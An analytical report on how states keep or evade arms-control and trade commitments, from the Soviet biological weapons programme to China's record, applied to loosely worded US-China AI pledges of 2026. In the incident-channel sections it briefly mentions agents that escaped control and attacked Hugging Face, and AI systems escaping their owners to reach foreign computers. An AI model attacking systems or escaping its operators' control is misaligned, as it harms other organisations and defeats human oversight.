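This partly supports Dodge's claim that governments keep quiet about violations. Bush and Thatcher complained mostly in private, but they, their ministers and their ambassadors raised complaints as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. The two leaders' discretion seems to have had more to do with German reunification and Gorbachev's weakness at home than with protecting a treaty that neither had negotiated.

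### What the complying states lost

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969, almost two and a half years before anyone signed the convention. According to Leitenberg's lecture slides, published by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, Britain had already stopped without announcing it, and the United States finished destroying its stocks in mid-1971. By that account, neither country had an offensive programme left for the convention to end. The convention also cannot have lulled Washington into giving up its programme, because Washington had already decided to do so for its own reasons, including the weapons' lack of military usefulness.

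The convention could still have harmed the complying states by making it illegal for them to return to biological weapons. For the United States, that option was probably worth little, since it did not resume its programme even after Pasechnik told it about the Soviet one.

Neglected defences are a more plausible loss. Zilinskas judges that every NATO country would have been poorly prepared for weapons that spread livestock and crop diseases. If governments spent less on guarding against such attacks because they trusted the convention, the lulling effect did damage. But they may have neglected these defences anyway, because nuclear war seemed the greater danger or because the United States was less aware of the threat once it no longer had an offensive programme. It is also hard to blame the signing for bad intelligence, which was already thin before 1972.

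Leitenberg points out that the original British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, and that the Americans and Soviets agreed on a text that left out both. Judging by the 1991 visits, inspections might not have caught Biopreparat, but they would have made its cover story harder to maintain. The two governments therefore chose a weak treaty when a stronger one was possible.

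The Soviet Union prepared spray systems for medium bombers and bomblets for dropping from aircraft. According to Leitenberg, Alaska was the only part of the continental United States that either could reach. Soviet designers never completed a long-range missile system to deliver the weapons. Western Europe and China were within range, so America's allies were in more danger than America. Many of the former Soviet scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought the main target was China, which did not join the convention until 1984.

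Throughout the programme, a Soviet biological attack on NATO would have risked a nuclear reply, and some officials in the Soviet defence ministry argued that their own nuclear arsenal made biological weapons unnecessary. Secrecy further reduced the weapons' value, because a country cannot deter an enemy with weapons the enemy does not know about. It also prevented Soviet diplomats from using the programme as a bargaining chip.

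The remaining benefit was an advantage in a major war. Zilinskas suggests that the General Staff may have wanted to infect the survivors of a nuclear exchange to slow America's recovery, though the delivery problem made this largely theoretical. In a long war in Europe, the weapons could have killed a great many people. Critics are right to count that risk as a loss to the countries that kept their word, even though the war never happened. But it is very hard to estimate how much harm biological weapons would have added to that done by nuclear weapons. Even Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in 900 pages, could not determine whom the Soviet leaders meant to attack or in what circumstances.

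But the Soviet Union also paid for a huge workforce, killed dozens of its own citizens at Sverdlovsk, and damaged its credibility when Gorbachev most needed Western goodwill. Ovchinnikov's fellow biologists may have been the clearest winners, because a second decree in 1974 directed money into civilian biotechnology as well.

### Why Moscow thought the Americans were cheating too

Soviet weapons scientists had to attend briefings where KGB officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some found the briefings crude, but others may well have believed them, because Nixon's decision looked suspicious from Moscow. In August 1972, according to Zilinskas, the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer research centre. The conversion had barely begun, and the minister complained that his tour was superficial.

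American publications added to the suspicion. In 1970 a US Army journal ran an article on weapons that would affect only particular ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have had official approval, and Soviet officers probably assumed the same was true in America. The usual Soviet theory was that Washington had closed its military laboratories for show and moved the work to universities and private companies, which was close to what Moscow was doing with Biopreparat.

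Not all of this suspicion was sincere. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities to help the generals get money. Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence officials must have known the American programme was over, even if they did not tell others. Moscow had also been accusing the United States of using biological weapons since 1949, and CISSM cites Soviet party documents showing that officials knew the Korean War accusations were fraudulent.

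But the United States had also lied. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general spying for the Americans, falsely told Moscow that the United States had kept a secret biological weapons programme after 1969. Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, links this and similar deceptions to a Soviet decision in January 1973 to intensify its own biological weapons work.

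There is good evidence that the deception took place. Leitenberg says that the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Moscow disinformation about chemical and biological research since 1965, and that after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the US offensive programme continued. The White House and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

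The effect of the deception operation is much less certain. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake", and the Bangor Daily News quotes them as saying it "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by his interviews, the operation had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true if the deception expanded one part of a programme that Moscow was going to build anyway.

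The dates do not fit Garthoff's account well. The Soviet leadership had approved the expansion by the end of 1971, more than a year before the decision he emphasises. A secret Soviet decree had called for preparations to match the American programme in August 1967, when that programme was real. Soviet spies also never found a site where the supposed secret work was going on. However, the party documents that do not mention the deception are weak evidence against his account, because they date from 1986 onwards, about fifteen years after the decisions in question. Most likely, the deception strengthened a belief that Soviet officials already held and found useful.

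The United States destroyed its biological weapons and let foreign journalists watch, but it still could not convince Moscow that it had disarmed. Without verification, even a country that keeps its pledge has trouble convincing the other side. American assurances about AI would be even harder for Beijing to believe, because private companies carry out most of the research.

### How far the case carries over to AI

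AI most resembles biology in being *dual-use*, meaning that the same people and equipment serve civilian and military purposes. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, recalls that during early efforts to control biological weapons, people even considered restricting breweries, because their equipment could also produce germs. Similarly, nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether its chips are training a customer service program or a tool for breaking into power grids. A government that wanted to hide forbidden AI work would not need to create a civilian front like Biopreparat, since its commercial AI industry would already provide cover.

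This ambiguity also causes false alarms. Lewis mentions that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after wrongly concluding from satellite images and soil samples that the plant was making weapons. A government could likewise mistake ordinary commercial AI training for a breach and retaliate against a country that had kept its pledge.

Commercial release makes AI easier to monitor than Soviet biological weapons were. Biopreparat never sold its weapons, so foreigners had no samples to examine, whereas AI companies need customers and usually release new models to get them. China's open-weight models are the easiest to test because anyone can download their trained parameters. But a company can keep its best model for internal use, so rivals can learn only its minimum capability from the models it releases.

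Any country with a vaccine industry has most of what it needs for a biological weapons programme, whereas training a frontier AI model takes large numbers of advanced chips that only a few companies can make. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much computing power a country has, even when they can't see how it is used.

The benefits of cheating also differ, in a way that makes AI look more dangerous than biological weapons. Lewis describes biological weapons as easy to make but hard to use, since they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. The Soviet Union spent about two decades building an arsenal that could only have been useful in a catastrophic war. A secretly developed AI model could be useful from the day it was finished, by writing software, finding weaknesses in foreign networks or speeding up research on its successor.

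## How can a government break a pledge without breaking its words?

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention under any interpretation when its designers built bomblets to spread germs. A more careful government can often get much of what it wants through *compliance with the letter only*, which means doing things that an agreement's wording allows but that defeat its purpose. This needs no secrecy, so better spying does little to stop it, and the other side has no violation to prove.

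If one country exploits a gap in a shared pledge, the other can respond by exploiting it too. A country therefore loses from the gap mainly when it follows the pledge's purpose while its rival follows only the wording.

### Three Cold War texts

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not name any germs. It forbids a state to hold any kind or amount of a biological agent that it cannot justify by a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people. Whether a flask of anthrax is legal therefore depends on why its owner has it and how much that purpose requires. A laboratory testing a vaccine needs live anthrax, and the convention sets no amount above which this explanation stops being believable.

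The article also bans weapons and equipment "designed to use" such agents for hostile purposes, with no exception for protective work, so the bomblets were a plain breach. But a fermenter grows germs and does not deliver them, so an idle factory arguably falls outside the ban. On a narrow reading, the Soviet standby plants did not breach the treaty until they produced something, although the weapons work they served plainly did. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is tighter. Its ban on chemicals also depends on their purpose, but it requires states to declare and destroy their weapons factories and limits each country to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for permitted uses.

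SALT I, the 1972 agreement that froze missile launchers, had a simpler gap. It barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" long-range missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but it did not define "heavy". The Americans had asked for a definition and the Soviets had refused. On the day of signing, the American delegation stated for the record that it would consider any missile significantly larger in volume than the biggest existing light one to be heavy, but the Soviets never accepted this definition.

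The Soviet Union then replaced many of its older light missiles with the SS-19, which was much larger than its predecessor and carried six warheads. Washington had wanted to prevent this because the SS-19 made the Soviet force far more threatening to American missile silos. American officials raised the issue with Moscow in 1975, but they could not accuse it of a violation. Critics who called the SS-19 cheating were wrong about the law, because the Americans had known before signing that the two sides disagreed about the meaning of "heavy", and a one-sided statement could not bind the other party.

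The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of the same year shows the value of clearer wording. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983, American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land.

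Moscow answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a loophole the treaty allowed. But satellites could photograph the radar's position and direction, which made little sense for space tracking. In 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar openly broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. The admission took six years, but the radar never entered service. The clause about location and direction had given the Americans a violation they could prove, unlike the word "heavy".

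The United States tried to use looser wording elsewhere in the ABM Treaty. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed countries to develop and test space-based defences that used new physical principles, such as lasers. Most people had understood the treaty to ban this. Reagan kept his programme within the older, stricter reading but insisted that he did not have to. Senators objected to the new reading, and the Clinton administration dropped it in 1993.

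Some gaps in pledges exist because one side wants them. An Obama-era talk to American diplomats, published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites Russian and Chinese proposals to prevent an arms race in outer space. The drafts would ban the space-based weapons in which the two countries feared an American advantage, but allow their own ground-based weapons for attacking satellites.

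### Two accounts of the September summit

The United States and China published separate accounts of the September 2026 summit in Washington. Most of the American wording is in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's official English-language list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
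|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |
| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honour its commitment not to develop one |

The two governments agree in outline that they want talks about risks and benefits, and a way to communicate about incidents. Their sentences on these two points match so closely that officials probably worked from a common draft and then changed the name.

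The name seems to matter more to Washington than to Beijing. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Four days after the summit, Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new term, as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The Korea Times reported that he justified the change by saying that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". His objection to the word's tone suggests he did not mean to change what the talks cover.

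A later government might still use this difference. The American text applies "super intelligence" to "the applicable emerging technologies" but doesn't specify which ones. A future administration that didn't want to disclose an accident could adopt the researchers' narrower sense of the term and argue that the system involved was not advanced enough to count. Beijing could reply that its own text covers all AI, and both governments would be quoting their own documents correctly. This is unlikely while Trump uses the term for everything, but a single agreed text would rule it out.

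The difference over Iran is more substantial. Washington's version is a flat rule about what Iran may have, while Beijing's rests on Iran's own promise and would have much less force if Iran renounced that promise. The two governments' accounts had also differed after the Beijing summit in May. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* noted that Washington claimed agreement on Iran and on denuclearising North Korea in its fact sheet, but that Chinese statements affirmed neither. An American account of a Chinese promise on AI is therefore worth checking against what Beijing has published.

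Even the date of the next talks came in three versions. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's commerce ministry expected them "before the end of November". The ministry also said that the dialogue was part of the two countries' trade consultations and that a first session had already taken place. If the dialogue is part of the trade consultations, either government could suspend it over a tariff dispute and say that it had broken no promise about AI.

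### Bessent's words and Beijing's

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worded the Shenzhen pledge on military AI three ways in one interview. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

These are different rules. Taken literally, the first lets the machine decide as long as a person is involved somehow. The second forbids autonomy only in major actions, so an army could let drones choose their own targets in minor ones, and enough minor actions can add up to an offensive. The third covers only the launch, so a general could order an attack and then leave the machines to fight it for a month.

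The official Chinese account does not mention the military in its passage on AI. Rediff (2026), an Indian news site, quotes Bessent alongside a Xinhua report in which Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, a Romanian report on the Chinese readout, adds that he wanted more communication and coordination to this end. Xi was urging both countries to act, not recording a rule they had accepted. The readout did say that both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but a pledge to cooperate more does not prohibit any military use of AI.

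Xi's phrase would also cover a runaway commercial system such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it may restrict armed forces much less. In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it described them so narrowly that a weapon would count only if, among other things, it could not be switched off once started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. If Beijing means the same by "human control" today, a weapon with an off switch might satisfy the pledge.

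The United States has also kept its wording loose. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what counted as "appropriate" depended on the weapon and the circumstances.

The episode resembles the dispute over heavy missiles, but the record is weaker, because the Americans formally delivered their interpretation to the Soviet delegation in 1972, while Bessent gave his to a television channel. If Chinese forces later let AI direct a large cyberattack, Washington could accuse Beijing of breaking its word, and Beijing could truthfully say that it had never published such a promise.

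### Keeping a human in the chain

The Lima pledge of 2024, on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, is tighter than the Shenzhen one. A government could still do any of the following and claim to have honoured it:

| Conduct | The government's defence | How it defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| An officer approves a machine's launch recommendation within seconds | A human made the decision | Nobody had time to question the machine |
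| AI decides which warnings and options reach the president | The president chose freely | The machine's errors shaped the choice |
| A leader orders a system in advance to launch if it detects certain signs of attack | A human decided beforehand | No human judges the actual event |
| A human approves a strike, and AI picks the targets and the number of warheads | The pledge covers only the decision to use the weapons | The machine settles how many people die |
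| AI-directed conventional forces attack the enemy's nuclear command posts | They used no nuclear weapon | The enemy may fire its own before it loses them |

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system for launching on an order given in advance. The system, called Perimeter, could send launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership. It reportedly kept a small crew in a bunker to make the final decision. A modern version without the crew is easy to imagine, and its owner could still say that a human had switched it on.

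How much a human in the chain adds depends on how much time they have and whether they can check the machine against anything else. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes, doubted that a real attack would begin with so few missiles, and reported a false alarm. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in the Gulf mistook a British Tornado for an incoming missile. Its crew, with roughly a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

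Commercial and military pressure favors the second kind of case, since speed is much of the reason for using AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want the technology so they can make decisions faster than their adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions must stay with people. A better-worded pledge could require two people to confirm a launch using information that no AI system had filtered. It could not require them to take long, because a missile travels between the two continents in about half an hour and one fired from a submarine can arrive sooner.

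The Lima pledge still rules out a machine that launches on its own authority with no prior human order, which is the case that frightens most people. It doesn't cover the likelier failures, in which a person formally decides but has little to base the decision on except the machine's output.

### What is an AI incident?

The incident channel has the opposite problem, because its wording is so open that almost anything could fall under it. The original Chinese text, printed in Yicai's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), uses 事件 (*shijian*), which can mean any notable event. The drafters did not use 事故 (*shigu*), the separate Chinese word for an accident.

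Before the summit, Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that "could threaten national security", but he did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Neither published text contains even that national security limit. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent's suggested topics for future talks included uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

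Recent events show how much depends on the definition of an AI incident. The attack on Hugging Face was an accident that harmed another American company. Whether Washington would have owed Beijing a warning about it depends on whether the danger has to reach the other country. Bessent has also complained of Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, which are deliberate. On 8 September, The Straits Times reports, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output. Washington could call that an AI incident, while Beijing calls the accusation groundless. A channel meant for accidents would soon fill up with complaints if both sides used it for all three kinds of event.

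A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is much more exact. Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement specifies the weapon, the kinds of incident and the danger that trigger the duty to notify.

The September texts contain no such duty. The two countries agreed to *establish* a channel, so a government could set one up, never use it, and still keep its promise. China has left such lines unanswered before. When the Pentagon asked for a call after shooting down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined. The most useful improvement to the AI channel would be a promise to report a short list of events, starting with any AI system that escapes its owner's control and reaches computers in the other country.

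### The case for loose wording

Diplomats often choose vague words, knowing the risks, because the alternative is no agreement. If the Americans had insisted on defining "heavy" in 1972, they might have lost the freeze on launchers. Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Two leaders who feel that way will not sign a detailed list of prohibitions, but they might agree on a principle that their officials can build on.

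Fixed rules also become outdated, a problem the Hudson Institute talk calls "lock-in". It cites the ABM Treaty. The United States came to see the treaty as a harmful constraint once it worried more about North Korea than about Moscow, and in December 2001 it announced that it would withdraw. AI changes much faster than missile defence did. For example, a limit on the computing power used to train a model would restrict companies less and less as they learned to get the same ability from smaller training runs.

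The Biological Weapons Convention provides the best argument for breadth. A list of banned germs drawn up in 1972 would have missed the ones Soviet scientists later engineered. Article I covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covered these without amendment. The trouble came from leaving states to judge their own purposes and quantities, not from covering so many agents. An AI pledge could likewise cover every kind of AI system and still be exact about what the signatories must do, such as how soon they must report an escape.

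Vague terms can also become more precise. In the statement that Mint quotes, China's foreign ministry suggested that countries could "seek consensus" on the technology's name as AI develops. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told The Straits Times that the substance would come only after the two sides had built mutual trust. If they meet regularly, they will have chances to define "major" and "incident" more narrowly.

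Experience with missiles suggests that they should not wait long. SALT II, signed in 1979, finally defined a heavy missile. By then the Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of SS-19s and would not give them up, so the negotiators drew the line just above the SS-19, making it the largest missile that counted as light.

Vague wording also helps officials who would rather not notice a problem. According to the Hudson Institute talk, President Bill Clinton once admitted that American sanctions laws gave his administration an incentive to "fudge" its assessments of weapons transfers by countries such as China. A term like "major military actions" would let officials decide that whatever China had done was minor, without having to fudge anything. Beijing's critics already see similarly vague wording in Xi's 2015 statements on the Spratly Islands and cyber theft, and Chinese officials who read Bessent's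 interview closely could make the same complaint about him.

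## How well has China kept its international commitments?

China's record is mixed. American officials who doubt its word usually cite the Spratly Islands, Hong Kong and cyber theft. These are fair examples, but they omit the trade rulings China obeyed and the territorial claims it gave up to settle its borders. Because these promises differ so much, asking which kinds China keeps is more useful than giving it a single score.

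### Trade

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 on stricter terms than most members had accepted. It promised in a binding treaty to cut tariffs, let foreign companies into banking, telecoms and other services, and stop demanding their technology in return for permission to invest. It also accepted the WTO's dispute system, in which outside judges can allow the winner of a case to retaliate with tariffs.

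Within a decade of joining the WTO, China had cut its average tariff from about 15 percent to under 10 and rewritten thousands of laws and regulations. American officials had hoped for a deeper change. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2025) complained that after 23 years of membership China "still embraces a state-directed, non-market approach". It added that this approach had grown stronger over the past decade (Finn 2025, *USTR Report Criticizes WTO Compliance by China*). The next edition, USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), contains about fifty pages of specific complaints, including some about subsidies, technology transfer and poultry. Some of the complaints are about broken rules, while others are about an economic system that China's entry terms did not clearly require it to abandon. Since 2023, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, has responded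 with an annual report on American compliance.

China has a better record of complying with individual WTO rulings. In August 2014 the WTO's appeal judges upheld a decision against its export quotas on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. China dropped the quotas a few months later, although they had let its own manufacturers buy the metals more cheaply than foreign rivals could. In other cases it complied slowly. In 2012 the WTO ruled against its barriers to foreign companies that process card payments, but no American card network got a licence until 2020.

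China obeyed the WTO's ruling against its earlier rare earth restrictions for ten years, then brought back tight controls on the same metals in 2025 on a different legal basis, using export licences that it justified on national security grounds. The WTO is also less able to settle disputes than it was, because the United States has refused to approve new appeal judges, and losing countries can now appeal to a court that is unable to hear their cases.

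The Phase One trade deal, which Trump signed in January 2020, set exact dollar targets. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at the 2017 rate. Inside U.S. Trade's *Bown* splits this into $76.7 billion extra in 2020 and $123.3 billion in 2021. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, used both countries' customs data to track the goods purchases each month, a method he set out in *Here's How Much China Has Bought From the U.S* (2020).

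China bought 57 percent of the US exports it had promised to buy, according to *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (Bown, 2022). The Wire China (2022) gives the totals as $288.8 billion bought out of $502.4 billion promised. Two years of purchases at the 2017 rate would have come to $302.4 billion, almost $14 billion more than China bought.

Beijing says it honoured the agreement, and blames the pandemic and American export restrictions. Bown partly accepts the excuse. He says governments should not make deals that they cannot fulfil when something unexpected happens. Fox Business' *China stiffed US on Trump Phase 1 trade agreement* reports that he also blamed Trump's trade war in his study. But USTR (2025) found that China carried out several of its promises on intellectual property only partly or not at all, which the pandemic does not explain. The agreement had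 no outside judge, and although Washington could have imposed tariffs for a breach, it never did so over the missing purchases.

### The South China Sea

On 25 September 2015, at a White House press conference with Barack Obama, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, where it was building artificial islands on reefs that several neighbours also claim. No joint text recorded the statement. By the end of 2016, satellite photographs showed anti-aircraft guns on the new islands, and in 2018 American officials reported anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of them.

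Beijing says that these are necessary defences on its own territory and blames American naval patrols for militarising the area. Anyone who relied on the ordinary meaning of Xi's words was misled, although he had described only an intention, which can change, and had not defined militarisation.

The 2016 arbitration concerned a clearer breach, because China was bound by a treaty. It ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, and the convention allows members to take many maritime disputes to arbitration. The Philippines brought a case against China in 2013. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea.

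China refused to take part and called the award null and void. It argued that the case was really about who owned the islands, which the convention does not cover, and about sea boundaries, which China had excluded from arbitration in 2006. The tribunal rejected most of these objections. Under the convention, a tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction and its award is final, so China's legal position is weak. But nobody can enforce the award. After a friendlier president took office in Manila, China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef, but its coast guard later drove many of them away. In September 2025 Beijing declared a nature reserve there.

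China has been much more flexible about its land borders. By 2008 it had settled, in stages, its river border with Russia, where the two countries had nearly gone to war in 1969. Russia handed over several islands, and China accepted Russian ownership of about half of Heixiazi, a large island near Khabarovsk, after having claimed all of it. In a settlement completed in 2011, Tajikistan ceded about 1,000 square kilometres and China gave up its claim to some 27,000 more. China has kept both agreements. Beijing can therefore compromise on territory when it values calm relations with a neighbour more than the land.

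### Hong Kong

In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, a treaty registered with the United Nations, China promised that after Britain returned Hong Kong in 1997, the city would run its own affairs except defence and foreign policy. It would keep its own courts and its freedoms of speech, press and assembly, and its way of life would not change for fifty years.

On 30 June 2020, after a year of mass protests in Hong Kong, China's national legislature imposed a security law on the city, bypassing the city's own legislature. The law sets penalties of up to life in prison for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. It lets the city's leader choose which judges may hear these cases and allows mainland courts to try some of them.

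Britain called the law a clear and serious breach of the autonomy and rights promised in the treaty. In March 2021, after Beijing changed the city's election rules to screen out opponents, Britain declared that China was in a state of continuing non-compliance.

China says the promises about Hong Kong in the Joint Declaration, its treaty with Britain, were a statement of its own policies, and that Britain lost any right to supervise them in 1997. A foreign ministry spokesman said in 2017 that the declaration was a historical document with no practical significance. China's position is hard to reconcile with the text, in which both governments agree to implement all of it. The promises were also meant to last fifty years from 1997, so they would have been pointless if they had stopped binding China that year.

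Beijing's stronger argument is that national security is a matter for the central government, and that Hong Kong had failed for 23 years to pass the security law its constitution required. But even if Beijing had the right to legislate, it had promised to respect free speech and a free press. In December 2025 a Hong Kong court convicted Jimmy Lai, the founder of a pro-democracy newspaper that closed in 2021, of colluding with foreign forces.

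No court can settle the dispute, because the treaty has no arbitration clause and China does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Foreign governments responded by sanctioning officials and offering visas to people who wanted to leave Hong Kong, which did little to change China's position. China has kept the parts of the arrangement that make money for it, including Hong Kong's separate currency, customs rules and commercial law.

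### Cyber theft

At the 2015 summit that produced the Spratly statement, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Both governments published the promise. Washington had indicted five Chinese officers for such theft the year before, and American officials signaled just before Xi's visit that sanctions were ready.

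The security company FireEye found that break-ins by groups it believed to be based in China fell from around 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But much of the fall came before the agreement. The indictments probably explain part of it, as does Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which put stray hacking units under tighter control.

By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. China denied it, as it denies all such charges. No public count of the later intrusions is as clear as the one that showed the fall, so it is hard to say how much theft resumed. The timing suggests that Beijing held back while it hoped to avoid American penalties, and had less reason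 to do so once the trade war had begun in 2018.

Not all Chinese hacking breaks this promise. The intrusions into American telephone networks that came to light in 2024 were espionage, which the 2015 agreement does not mention.

### Arms control

Nuclear testing is the closest parallel to an unverified AI pledge. China announced a moratorium in July 1996, after 45 explosions, and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that September. China probably gave up more by stopping than the United States did, because the United States had carried out over a thousand tests and had far more data. Neither country has ratified the treaty, so it is not in force and nobody can demand an inspection under it.

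In February 2026 the State Department accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 and muffling the blast in an underground cavity. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory. Washington had previously expressed only concerns. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the department's April 2025 compliance report did not mention such a test. The information may still have been classified then, since Hansler and Atwood (2026), in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, report that officials had declassified it by the time of the accusation.

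Public evidence does not settle whether China conducted a nuclear test. Christopher Yeaw, the American official responsible for arms control, called the event a "probable explosion" in a speech covered in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The test ban organisation detected two tremors twelve seconds apart, but they were too weak for it to identify the cause. Norwegian seismologists could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Yeaw also said that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to its test site as the United States allows near its own. That refusal deprives China of a good way to refute the allegation, but it does not prove that China conducted a test.

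Beijing calls the accusation a pretext for new American tests. That suspicion has some basis, because Trump had already announced in October 2025 that testing would resume. In August 2026 Yeaw was still citing suspected Chinese tests to justify American preparations, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. The Polish research institute PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* reports that construction is as intense at the Russian and American test sites as at the Chinese one. Chinese state media present the moratorium as a success, and China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) marked its thirtieth anniversary by praising China's "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

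If China did cheat, how much it gained would depend on the size of the explosion. A 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang cites, found that explosions below 100 tons of TNT equivalent help mainly with safety and simple low-yield bombs. Between 100 and 1,000 tons, a country can start to improve its warhead designs.

China kept its promises on missile exports better as the wording of those promises improved. In 1992 it told Washington in writing that it would follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict sales of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. American intelligence agencies nevertheless concluded that China had sent M-11 missiles to Pakistan. The M-11 had an advertised range of 280 kilometres with a warhead heavier than 500 kilograms, but a lighter warhead would take it past the 300-kilometre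 limit.

A joint statement in 1994 closed this gap by covering any missile "inherently capable" of exceeding both figures. In 2000 China promised not to help any country build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and two years later it published a list of controlled exports. Sales of complete long-range missiles became rare, but in 2024 Washington was still imposing sanctions on Chinese firms for supplying Pakistan's missile programme. Beijing replies that it controls exports strictly and that unilateral sanctions are illegal.

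Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, China declared former weapons factories and has let international inspectors into its chemical plants hundreds of times. It had a strong reason to join, because the treaty obliges Japan to clear up the chemical weapons it abandoned in China in 1945. However, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that for 2021 the State Department could not decide whether China had fully complied, because China was studying drug-like agents and toxins that might have military uses.

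On biological weapons, the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) accuses Russia and North Korea of violations but expresses only concerns about China. The department uses "violation" when it has determined that one occurred, and "concern" when the facts or the law are still uncertain. Its concerns about China are military research on toxins and a lack of information on whether China ever dismantled its old weapons programme.

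The US State Department believes China had a biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, so if the department is right, China was in breach for several years. China says it never had such a programme, and its annual declarations since 1989 have never mentioned one. Outsiders cannot judge between the two accounts because the department publishes little of its evidence, a practice that the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised in 2020.

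### What separates the kept promises from the broken ones

| Promise | Exact terms | Outside judge or inspector | Costly reaction to a breach | Core sovereignty issue for Beijing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths ruling | Yes | Yes | Likely | No | Kept for ten years |
| Phase One purchases | Yes | No | No | No | Broken |
| Spratly statement | No | No | No | Yes | Broken in substance |
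| 2016 arbitral award | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Rejected |
| Hong Kong | Partly | No | Moderate | Yes | Broken, by Britain's account |
| Cyber theft | Partly | No | In 2015, less by 2018 | No | Kept for a time |
| Missile exports | From 1994 | No | Yes | No | Partly kept |
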